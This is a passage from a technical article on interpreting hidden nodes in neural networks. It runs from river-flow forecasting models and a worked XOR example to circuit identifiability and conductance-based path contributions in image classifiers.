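|---|---|---|
| Low flows | Node 2 supplies most; node 1 adds up to 20 percent at very low flows | Node 1 supplies about 60 percent in the training event |
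| High flows | Node 3 takes over | Node 2 takes over |
| Reported threshold in the training event | About 2,000 litres per second | About 1,000 litres per second |

Nodes with the same number in the two networks do not correspond, and the two thresholds may not measure quite the same thing. The first is the flow at which nodes begin to contribute, and the second is the flow at which the larger share passes from one node to the other. Still, the number and sizes of the parts clearly changed with the number of nodes.

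Fernando and Shamseldin consider this useful because the modeller can choose how finely to divide the flow. They conclude that two nodes are enough for this stream, one for what seems like baseflow and one for high flows. But this flexibility is a serious problem for interpreting the nodes physically, because the stream has only one baseflow in any given hour, however the network is trained. If the low-flow node represents baseflow, then baseflow makes up at most a fifth of a very low forecast in the first network and more than half of a low forecast in the second. In the event with the lowest flows, the two-node network's low-flow component came entirely from node 1.

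The first figure is hard to accept for a stream in dry weather, when most of the water should be baseflow. Counting nodes 1 and 2 together as baseflow would bring the two networks into closer agreement, but the labels would then be chosen to fit the contributions, so the match with baseflow would no longer be evidence of what the nodes represent.

Another reason for doubt is that the network receives only past flows, with no rainfall or soil data, so it has no direct information about how water reached the stream. The same flow can consist of different mixtures of groundwater and runoff. Whether the flow is rising or falling could give the network some information about the mixture, but a node can respond to the level of flow without measuring where the water came from.

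A node can respond most strongly to low flow without representing baseflow. For example, suppose a simplified radial basis node with one input has a centre at 500 litres per second, a spread of 500 and an outgoing weight of 600. It contributes $600e^{-0.5}$, or about 364 litres per second, when the flow is 1,000, but only $600e^{-2}$, or about 81, when the flow rises to 1,500. Baseflow does not drop by three quarters because a storm has raised the stream. It normally continues underneath the flood, so "baseflow" would be the wrong label for this low-flow node.

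There is a good case for the more modest reading that the networks tracked real flow regimes. Fernando and Shamseldin found that the nodes' activity followed a consistent pattern, which held on events the network had not been trained on. They repeated the exercise with daily data from two contrasting catchments (areas of land that drain into a river) in different parts of the world. *Investigation of the internal functioning of the radial basis function neural network* (Fernando and Shamseldin, 2009) reports that three nodes again dominated at low, medium and high flows.

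However, some of that regularity comes from the type of node. Each radial basis node covers a region of the inputs, which here are past flows. If training spreads the centres out, as it did for the Kapakapanui, the nodes will specialise in different ranges of flow on almost any river. In 2007 Fernando and Shamseldin called for tests on other catchments before drawing firm conclusions about how the nodes' contributions relate to baseflow, interflow and surface flow, and in 2009 they described the match between nodes and flow components as crude.

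### Shares when nodes disagree

In a network like the Kapakapanui one, the nodes' contributions add up to the forecast, so their proportional contributions add up to 1. These behave like ordinary shares as long as every contribution is positive, as are the ones Fernando and Shamseldin describe. But a node with a negative outgoing weight makes a negative contribution, and the shares can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

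| Node 1 (litres per second) | Node 2 (litres per second) | Forecast | $PC_1$ | $PC_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +300 | +200 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| +900 | −400 | 500 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| +900 | −880 | 20 | 45 | −44 |

In the last row, node 1 contributes the same amount as in the row above, but its share is 25 times as large because the forecast is smaller. A share of 45 therefore reflects cancellation more than it reflects node 1's contribution. When the forecast is negative, each node's share has the opposite sign to its contribution. In the demand forecaster, the hot-day node pushes the forecast up by 1.0 GW, but its share is 1.0 divided by −1.5, or about −0.67.

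Dividing by the gross contribution avoids both problems. In the last row, node 1 would have a share of 900/1,780, or 51 percent, pushing the forecast up, and node 2 would have a share of 49 percent, pushing it down. These shares stay between 0 and 100 percent, and their directions show that the nodes offset each other. The shares no longer describe parts of the river's flow, but a negative contribution could not have been part of the flow either.

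Such disagreement is likely in the River Brosna network. See and colleagues found that one of its three hidden nodes closely tracked the observed flow by itself. The other two supplied a complex nonlinear correction, which acted differently at low-to-intermediate levels of a flood than at its upper levels. A correction can lower a forecast as well as raise it. They concluded that the network replicated different hydrological processes in different periods of a flood. Their description also fits a simpler explanation, in which one node makes a rough forecast and the other two adjust it. If so, none of the three nodes represents baseflow or surface flow, though the network may still forecast well.

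### From single nodes to the whole response

Some of the hydrologists who had interpreted hidden nodes later turned to testing how the whole network responds to its inputs and whether that response makes sense. Mount, Dawson and Abrahart (2013), in *Legitimising data-driven models*, credit the node studies, including Dawson and Abrahart's own work with Wilby, with useful insights into the parts of a network, but object that the studies did not show this overall response or whether it made sense. They also say that models that forecast from past flows alone have no real physical basis and should not be interpreted in physical terms. That would rule out interpreting a hidden node in the Kapakapanui network as baseflow, however the node behaved.

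Their method asks how much the forecast changes when one input changes slightly. For a network with sigmoid hidden nodes and a sigmoid output node, the answer follows from the chain rule. The slope of a sigmoid is its value times one minus its value, so with $w_{ij}$ as the weight from input $i$ to hidden node $j$,

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i} = \hat{y}(1-\hat{y})\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j\,h_j(1-h_j).$$

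Mount and colleagues multiply this by $x_i/\hat{y}$ to get a relative sensitivity. A value of 0.5 means that raising the input by 1 percent raises the forecast by about 0.5 percent. Each term in the sum is the effect through one hidden node, so opposing effects cancel in the relative sensitivity.

They calculated it for all 10,350 usable days in a 1980 to 2010 record of the River Ouse at Skelton, in northern England. Using actual days matters because successive flows are closely related, so holding the other inputs at their averages could describe conditions that never occur in the river. In their first set of networks, which forecast from the previous three days' flow at Skelton, the most recent day dominated, and the two earlier days had small effects in opposite directions. Mount and colleagues infer that mechanisms inside the networks largely cancelled the earlier days' influence, which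 they call redundant complexity. On the days kept back for validation, a simple linear regression did better than any of these networks, with a typical error of 21.7 cubic metres per second against about 26.3.

The second set forecast the flow at Skelton from the previous day's flow on three tributaries, the Swale, the Nidd and the Ure.

| Model | Validation error (cubic metres per second) | Response to the tributaries |
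|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden nodes | 21.94 | Smooth, but almost none to the Swale |
| 3 hidden nodes | 21.63 | Sometimes negative for the Nidd |
| 4 hidden nodes | 21.62 | Scattered at medium to high flows |
| 5 hidden nodes | 21.58 | Scattered at medium to high flows |
| Linear regression | 23.62 | Fixed for each tributary |

The five-node network was the most accurate by a narrow margin, but its response varied sharply between similar forecasts, which suggests that it had fitted peculiarities of individual days. The three-node network sometimes lowered its forecast for Skelton when more water was coming down the Nidd, which is hard to justify. Mount and colleagues preferred the two-node network, although it was not physically right either. It barely responded to the Swale, which typically accounts for around 40 percent of the flow at Skelton. A network can ignore a tributary and stay accurate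 if the other tributaries rise and fall with it. Mount and colleagues conclude that the network follows signals in the data and does not represent the physical movement of water.

The whole-response test makes it much easier to compare networks with two and three hidden nodes. Both networks take the same inputs and produce the same kind of forecast, so they can be compared without matching the nodes in one to the nodes in the other. Dawson, Mount and colleagues used this advantage to compare networks with a standard regression in *Sensitivity analysis for comparison, validation and physical-legitimacy of neural network-based hydrological models* (2014). All three models estimated a typical annual flood for 597 rural catchments in the United Kingdom from each catchment's area, rainfall, soil permeability, and lakes and reservoirs.

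Dawson and colleagues trained one network with nine hidden nodes for 4,000 rounds and a structurally identical one for 40,000 to make it overfit. The overtrained network had the best overall accuracy but responded least sensibly to its inputs. In some ranges, for example, it predicted smaller floods for catchments whose lakes and reservoirs held back less water. The other network mostly behaved sensibly when the remaining inputs were held at their medians, but broke down when they were set to values typical of large, wet catchments with little storage, for which there were few data. The regression has a readable formula, but its flood estimate was most sensitive to rainfall in dry catchments, which is difficult to explain physically.

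Response testing compares the network's behaviour with what a hydrologist expects, so a surprising response could mean that the expectation is wrong. It also cannot show which hidden node drove a forecast, because its result is a sum over all of them. These limits are acceptable when deciding whether to trust a flood forecaster in a new catchment, but they mean that response testing cannot establish whether node 2 represents baseflow. *Two decades of anarchy* (2012), a review by Wilby, Abrahart, Dawson, See, Shamseldin and others, calls for more objective and consistent ways to extract physical insights from networks.

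### Internal states in newer hydrological networks

Much of the later work uses long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a series one step at a time and carry forward a list of numbers, called cell states, as memory. Soil and snow also carry the effects of past weather forward, so cell states are a more natural place to look for stored water than a hidden node without memory. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from weather data and fixed facts about each catchment. The network received no measurements of soil moisture or snow depth.

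Lees and colleagues then fitted a probe, a linear regression that estimates soil moisture from all the cell states. Its estimates had a median correlation with an independent soil moisture dataset of between 0.85 and 0.90 for the upper three layers of soil and 0.77 for the deepest. In 33 snowy catchments, a similar probe for snow depth reached 0.84. As controls, they shuffled the data between catchments and shifted them in time. The probes did worse, so the match is unlikely to come only from patterns that all catchments or seasons share.

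They used all the cell states because an LSTM need not store soil moisture in a single cell. It could spread the information over many cells, or hold it as the difference between two. Suppose one cell state is soil moisture plus a large, unrelated quantity, and another is that quantity alone. Neither would correlate well with soil moisture, but subtracting the second from the first would recover it exactly. Checking each cell separately, as the studies of the 2000s did with hidden nodes, would miss this.

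A probe shows only that the network contains the information. Lees and colleagues argue that the network learned this information because it helps predict flow, which is plausible, since the network was trained only to predict flow. Testing whether a forecast depends on the soil moisture information would require an intervention, such as changing the cell states so that the probe's estimate rises and checking whether the predicted flow changes as it should.

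*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) says that the representations these networks learn are still only partly interpretable in physical terms. It also treats the choice between two and three nodes as a research question by examining how many internal state variables a catchment's flow requires. It uses units that have gates like those of an LSTM but must conserve water.

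Modellers can build physical quantities into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes hybrid models that put trainable parts inside a conventional river model, so soil moisture and baseflow are named quantities from the start. It reports that these hybrids are about as accurate as leading neural networks.

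A state designed to represent a physical quantity can still have the wrong values. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) tests a network called PECAN, whose cell states represent stored water by design, on a snowy watershed. The cell states rose and fell with satellite-based estimates of soil moisture, from day to day and month to month, but matched them much less closely on the location and extent of the wettest areas. Either the cell states or the estimates could be wrong, because under snow or frozen ground the satellite-based estimates rely heavily on a model.

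## An XOR network with several explanations that fit

Fernando and Shamseldin's interpretation of the Kapakapanui changed when they refitted their network with fewer nodes. A single network with fixed weights can also support more than one explanation. This is easiest to see in a network small enough for us to check every input.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant can produce this pattern. With any such sum, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas for XOR the totals are 0 and 2. A network therefore needs hidden nodes to compute it, and three ReLU nodes are enough:

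$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$\hat{y} = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$$

The first two nodes copy the inputs. The third is active only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND.

| Inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $-2h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
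| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In the last row, the nodes contribute +1, +1 and −2. Their gross contribution is 4, but the third node cancels the other two, so the net contribution and the output are both 0.

### Two accounts of the same numbers

*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post, imagines a professor who gives a network like this to two students and asks each how it computes XOR. They return with different explanations, and both explanations give the correct output for every input.

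The first student splits the −2 evenly between the two inputs:

$$\hat{y} = (h_1 - h_3) + (h_2 - h_3)$$

The first bracket is 1 only when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, and the second is 1 only when $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ is 0. Under this explanation, the network computes both brackets and combines them with OR, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

The second student groups the same terms differently:

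$$\hat{y} = (h_1 + h_2 - h_3) - h_3$$

Now the bracket is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Under this explanation, the network computes "OR but not AND".

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1 - h_3$ | $h_2 - h_3$ | Sum | $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ | $h_3$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
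| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum and the difference both match XOR on all four inputs. Addition gives the same result as OR here because the two one-sided signals are never both 1. Subtraction gives the same result as "but not" because AND is never 1 when OR is 0.

The students disagree about what $h_3$ is for. The first says it cancels each input's signal when the other input is also on. The second says half of its contribution stops OR from counting two inputs twice, and the other half cancels the result. Neither account is obviously simpler, since each has three logical steps.

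### How many explanations fit a small network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

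They tested two strategies. The first, "where-then-what", is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then work out what its nodes compute. The second, "what-then-where", is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that hold its intermediate values. The standard test of a match is an interchange intervention, which takes an internal value from one input, substitutes it for the corresponding value on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

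Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. In the XOR example, the first strategy found 85 circuits that reproduced the function. Each had about 536 readings on average that fitted its activations, for a total of roughly 45,500 combinations of circuit and reading. The second strategy found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network. Larger networks allowed more explanations. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity. A network trained to classify handwritten digits also had multiple circuits.

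A follow-up with small networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found that wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse connections were only weakly linked to there being a single circuit.

The count of 85 probably overstates the number of distinct explanations, because two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five language models. They extracted 75 circuits for one copying task, varying only how common the copied words were in the training data. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits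 shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. The same tests were able to detect a difference in small networks that the team had trained to follow two distinct rules.

Other cases of non-uniqueness are harder to dismiss. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took groups of 12 neurons from three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Replacing the 12 activations with those from the first-step question often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce it alone. Someone who found only one of these subsets could easily have presented it as the set of neurons responsible for the answer. Yavuz measured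 the effect by the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the text that the models generated with the non-overlapping subsets.

The two XOR accounts raise a different problem from either of these. Both describe the same circuit, with the same three nodes and weights, so finding the right circuit would not tell us which student is right.

### Interventions that cannot separate the accounts

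The network in *Paper Spotlight* passes its sum through a very steep sigmoid, which works almost like a threshold. Let us do the same and set the output to 1 if the sum is above one half and to 0 otherwise. Ablating each node to zero then gives the following outputs:

| Node ablated | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
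| $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No ablation can separate the two students' accounts, whatever baseline we use. The brackets in each account are combinations of the three nodes, and in both accounts they add up to $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ whatever values we put into the nodes. Each student can therefore explain both the second row and the last row, even though each row seems to favor one of them. The second row looks like evidence for the first student because removing $h_1$ seems to delete exactly the signal "$x_1$ but not $x_2$". The last row looks like evidence for the second student because removing AND leaves plain OR.

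Interchange interventions on each student's own signals do not help either. To test the first account, we start with the input (0, 1) and give the signal "$x_1$ but not $x_2$" the value it has on (1, 0), leaving the other signal unchanged. Both signals are now 1, which never happens on a real input. We can produce this state by setting the nodes to 1, 1 and 0. The sum is 2, so the output is 1, as OR requires.

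A test of the second account starts with (0, 0) and gives the AND signal the value it has on (1, 1), while keeping the OR signal at 0. Setting the nodes to 1, 0 and 1 does this. The sum is −1 and the output is 0, as "OR but not AND" requires. The remaining combinations of signals all occur on real inputs, so both accounts pass every test of this kind.

These results depend on the threshold. In the original network, which outputs the plain sum, the two interventions give 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Both accounts then fail as logic, though they are still correct as arithmetic. This would be a reason to correct both students, but not to prefer one of them.

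### Interventions that can separate them

An intervention can distinguish between the explanations if they also include where the network holds each signal. The Alignment Forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* illustrates this with causal scrubbing, a test that replaces internal values with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct, then measures how much worse the result gets.

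The post applied the test to a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, with a separate node for each partial sum. All 24 orders give the same total, but the test gave a worse score to explanations with the wrong partial sums, because each explanation was a claim about what particular nodes computed. The test could not distinguish between two explanations that treated a whole block of nodes as one step with the same output.

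Suppose we require that no node in an XOR student be assigned to more than one signal. In the second student, we can assign AND to $h_3$ and OR to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. If we copy the activation of $h_3$, or the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as a pair, from any input into any other, the thresholded output matches what "OR but not AND" predicts.

The first student cannot. The signal "$x_1$ but not $x_2$" needs $h_1$ to tell (1, 0) from (0, 0), because only that node differs between the two inputs. It also needs $h_2$ or $h_3$ to tell (1, 0) from (1, 1). By the same reasoning, "$x_2$ but not $x_1$" needs $h_2$, and also $h_1$ or $h_3$. Once $h_1$ is assigned to the first signal and $h_2$ to the second, both signals still need $h_3$, which can be assigned to only one of them.

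So this requirement favours "OR but not AND", but it can be challenged. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which interventions on separate nodes wrongly suggest that a network does not implement an algorithm, because the network implements it in combinations of nodes. The first student can argue that $h_1 - h_3$ is such a combination. The second student can reply that ReLU acts on each node separately, so dividing this layer into individual nodes is not arbitrary.

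Dropping the restriction altogether would be worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the analyst may use an arbitrarily complicated map between them. In one experiment, they used untrained language models with random weights and a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible enough map, interchange interventions agreed with the algorithm 100 percent of the time. A perfect score therefore means little unless the analyst has limited the map beforehand, for example to single nodes or to weighted sums of them.

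Even changing a weighted sum of activations can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a change can produce the expected output by switching on a usually inactive pathway. The intervention then succeeds without revealing how the network normally produces its output.

New inputs can also separate the explanations, provided each student says what the labels mean outside the original four cases. If both inputs are 0.5, the three activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the network's sum is 1. Suppose the first student had defined "$x_1$ but not $x_2$" as the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, or zero if it does not. This definition works on the original inputs but predicts a sum of 0 here, so the test refutes it. If the student had instead defined the signal as $h_1 - h_3$, the prediction would have been 1, which matches the network's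 sum.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which they aim to find. On this view, the two students cannot both be right, and if every available test supports their explanations equally, nobody has found the algorithm yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, without rejecting this realist view, that it makes identifiability essential. Anyone who claims to have recovered the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

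The paper takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model people use to predict and control the network. Several explanations can be acceptable if they predict the effects of interventions equally well. Once researchers have chosen which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure error, the network determines which explanations do best, so the choice is not a matter of taste. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Asking new questions can break a tie between explanations that answer all the current ones perfectly, but asking fewer cannot. Preferring simpler explanations sometimes helps, though many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for faithfulness and small size.

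The XOR network does not support the stronger conclusion in *Paper Spotlight* that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. Both students agree that $h_3$ computes AND on the four inputs, that it contributes −2 when it is active, and that without it the thresholded network would compute OR. They disagree only about how to group the −2 with the other contributions. An explanation of the node can include the facts they agree on without classifying the −2 as either one veto and one correction or two cancellations.

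The pragmatic view is therefore enough for explaining what this node does to the output, but it is less safe when people rely on an explanation in untested conditions. In another example from the causal scrubbing post, a program checks whether $1/x_0$ is less than $1/x_1$, and the explanation is that it checks whether $x_0$ is greater than $x_1$. The test used only the digits 1 to 9, for which the two checks always agree, so the explanation gets a perfect score. But for $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$, the program returns true, while the explanation implies that it should return false.

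## Image classifiers in which a node's effects cancel

Each node in the XOR network reached the output through a single weight. In a deeper network, a node passes its activation to many nodes in the next layer, and those nodes pass theirs on. Some of these routes may raise the output while others lower it, so a node's effects can cancel. Researchers have measured this in image classifiers, which are networks that give an image a score for each possible label.

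### Measuring a contribution through later layers

When more layers follow, a node has no single outgoing weight to multiply its activation by. The obvious replacement is the gradient, which gives activation times gradient:

$$h_j \, \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient describes only small changes around the current input, so it can miss a node's effect on the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network that doubles the input to get $h = 2x$ and then caps the result at 1, so $\hat{y} = \min(h, 1)$. (The paper prints max, which would not produce the cap it describes.) When $x = 1$, the node's activation is 2 and the output is saturated at 1. Raising or lowering $h$ slightly does not change the output, so the gradient is zero, and so is activation times gradient. Yet ablating the node to zero takes the output from 1 to 0.

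Conductance avoids this problem by following the node while the input moves in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value:

$$C_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual value of input $i$, $x'_i$ is its baseline value, such as a black pixel, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the line from the baseline to the actual input. At each point on the line, $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is how fast the node's activation changes with input $i$, and $\partial \hat{y}/\partial h_j$ is how fast the output changes with the activation. The integral adds up the product of these two rates along the line, and the sum covers all the inputs.

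There is a simpler way to write this. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that conductance equals

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, this means taking many small steps along the line, multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the node's activation, and adding up the results. For the capped network with a baseline of $x' = 0$, four steps are enough:

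| Change in $h$ | Gradient | Gradient times change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The conductance is 1, which matches the effect of ablation. The node earns all of it before the output reaches the cap.

Activation times gradient can also be too large. If the output is $\max(0, h - 1)$ and $h$ is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but activation times gradient is 1.1 because the gradient is 1. Conductance is 0.1, because the gradient is zero until $h$ passes 1.

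| | $\min(h, 1)$ with $h = 2$ | $\max(0, h - 1)$ with $h = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.1 |
| Activation | 2 | 1.1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1.1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 |

If the gradient is constant along the line, it comes out of the integral, leaving the gradient times $h_j - h'_j$, where $h'_j$ is the node's activation on the baseline input. If that baseline activation is zero, the result is activation times gradient. The two measures therefore differ only when the later layers respond differently at different points on the line, and they would always agree in the demand forecaster.

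It is less clear how much the difference matters in trained classifiers. In the image ablation test described earlier, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the ablation effect, lower than the correlation for activation times gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues also ran a second test, in which they used each measure to pick a few filters and trained a simple classifier on those filters to tell five labels apart. Averaged over four sets of labels, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for activation times gradient and 47 percent for activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88, 84 and 60 percent.

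Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance and gradient times the difference from the baseline activation were almost equally accurate on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They ablated a tenth of the neurons in a layer and compared the change in output with the change each measure predicted. The average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient measure, and in the next layer it was 255.5 and 255.3. They caution against relying on the gradient measure elsewhere, though it takes less computation, because of saturation. Together, these tests are good evidence against using activation alone, but they do not settle when conductance is worth the extra computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply this kind of integral inside a network, and notes that recent benchmarks leave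 it out.

### Completeness

The conductances of all the nodes in a hidden layer add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j C_j = \hat{y}(x) - \hat{y}(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It holds because, over a small step along the line, the change in the output is the sum of each node's change in activation times its gradient, and adding up the steps gives the whole change. Activation times gradient is not complete, since the capped network has an output of 1 and this method accounts for none of it.

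The sum must include everything that carries information at that depth. In many transformers, including those that classify images, information can bypass a group of nodes, so that group's contributions alone do not add up to the full change. Adding contributions from two successive layers would count the same change twice.

Completeness also does not guarantee that a node's conductance equals the effect of ablating it. In the earlier network whose output was a maximum, the conductances added up correctly, but ablating the larger node changed the output by far less than its conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that conductance is guaranteed to match the effect of ablation only when all the neurons in the layer are ablated together.

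The baseline matters as much for contribution scores as it does for ablation. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests explanations of a model of the fly's visual system, compared importance scores with the effects of replacing components with their averages. Scores from integrated gradients, the method that conductance extends to hidden nodes, had a rank correlation of 0.12 with those effects when the baseline was zero and 0.57 when it was the averages. For a simpler gradient method, the same change raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.88. A poor match between a contribution and an ablation may therefore mean only that they were measured against different baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such scores have meaning only relative to choices like the baseline and the path, and that researchers should report those choices.

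The path matters because, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes, a hidden node's activation can rise and fall even when the inputs move in a straight line. If the output is more sensitive to the node while its activation rises than while it falls, the node can have a nonzero conductance even though its activation is zero at both ends of the path. An analyst who finds a large conductance for an inactive node should check for this before treating the result as an error.

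Completeness allows large effects in opposite directions, because positive and negative terms can cancel in the sum. Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for such opposing effects in a network that rates the sentiment of reviews. For each of 100 texts, they divided the size of the filters' net ablation effect by their gross effect. The ratio would be 1 if all the filters had effects in the same direction, but it was far below 1 for most texts.

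### An idle node or strong paths that cancel

The review network shows disagreement between nodes. To see how the effects of a single node can cancel, suppose a node with activation $h$ feeds two nodes in the next layer, and $g$ is the activation of some other node:

$$p = \max(0, h), \qquad q = \max(0,\ h - 2g), \qquad \hat{y} = 5p - 5q$$

When $h$ is 1 and $g$ is 0, the path through $p$ adds 5 and the path through $q$ subtracts 5. When $g$ is 1, it switches $q$ off, so only the path through $p$ remains. The table compares $h$ with an idle node whose outgoing weights are all zero, using zero baselines throughout.

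| Node | Path through $p$ | Path through $q$ | Net | Change if the node is ablated | Change if only the path through $q$ is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelling, $g = 0$ | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Cancelling, $g = 1$ | +5 | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

On inputs where $g$ is 0, neither conductance nor ablation can distinguish the cancelling node from the idle one, because both methods measure a node's net effect, which is zero in each case. Removing the cancelling node because it has no effect when $g$ is 0 would change the output by 5 when $g$ is 1, where its effects no longer cancel.

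Measuring the paths separately reveals the difference. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, do this by extending conductance from nodes to paths. A path goes through one node in each layer. For a path through nodes with activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ in three successive hidden layers, the contribution is

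$$C_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_3}\,\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial h_2}\,\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{d h_1}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Each factor is the effect of one node on the next, and the last factor is the change in the first node as the input moves from the baseline. The paths through a node sum to its conductance, and all the paths in the network sum to the change in output, so completeness holds for paths, nodes and layers. Liu and colleagues say that the path formula is equivalent to one from 2020. They add a proof of completeness at every level and use it to measure cancellation.

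They call paths with positive contributions excitatory and paths with negative contributions inhibitory, terms from neuroscience. To measure cancellation, they divide the paths' gross contribution by the size of their net contribution. The ratio is 1 when all the contributions have the same sign, and it grows as the positive and negative contributions come closer to cancelling.

Their most detailed example is a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They picked a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active and often important, but whose activation was a poor guide to its contribution. On images of a 3, this neuron was active but added almost nothing to the score for "3". The neuron connects to that score through 16,384 paths, one for each pair of neurons in the next two layers. The excitatory and inhibitory totals across these paths almost cancelled,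 though they were about as large as when the neuron strongly raised the score for "9" or lowered the score for "8".

Liu and colleagues chose this neuron for its unusual behaviour, so it cannot show how common cancellation is. To find out, they examined all 128 neurons in the layer, with every combination of ten kinds of image and ten output scores. The neuron had some effect in 12,400 of these 12,800 cases. They split each effect first over the neuron's 128 connections to the next layer and then over its 16,384 full paths. The cancellation ratio was roughly three times as large for full paths as for connections. Two more networks, trained from different random starts, gave almost the same distribution. Among neurons with the same net contribution, some had a large gross contribution and others a small one, so both explanations of a small net effect occurred.

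Part of the threefold increase is arithmetic, because splitting connections into paths can raise the ratio but never lower it. For example, a contribution of +2 can split into +5 and −3, whose sizes add up to 8, but never into parts whose sizes add up to less than 2. The ratio's size is still informative, but ratios from different networks are comparable only if the paths are equally detailed.

Liu and colleagues report a more direct figure for a model of the mouse retina. The model takes 30 frames of film and predicts the firing rates of 36 recorded cells. It has two hidden layers of 16 filters, so each cell's prediction uses 256 paths between filters. With the average image as the baseline, the gross contribution over time was 6.2 times the net contribution for the median cell, with a range from 2.7 to 12.8. Inhibitory paths made up 45 percent of the gross contribution. The median ratio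 was 8.2 with a grey screen as the baseline and 6.4 with a black screen, so cancellation was strong with all three baselines, although its exact size varied.

They also applied the method to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions. Contributions from paths through a head in each of two layers largely cancelled, leaving a small net effect. The pattern also varied between images with the same label, and some contributions changed sign.

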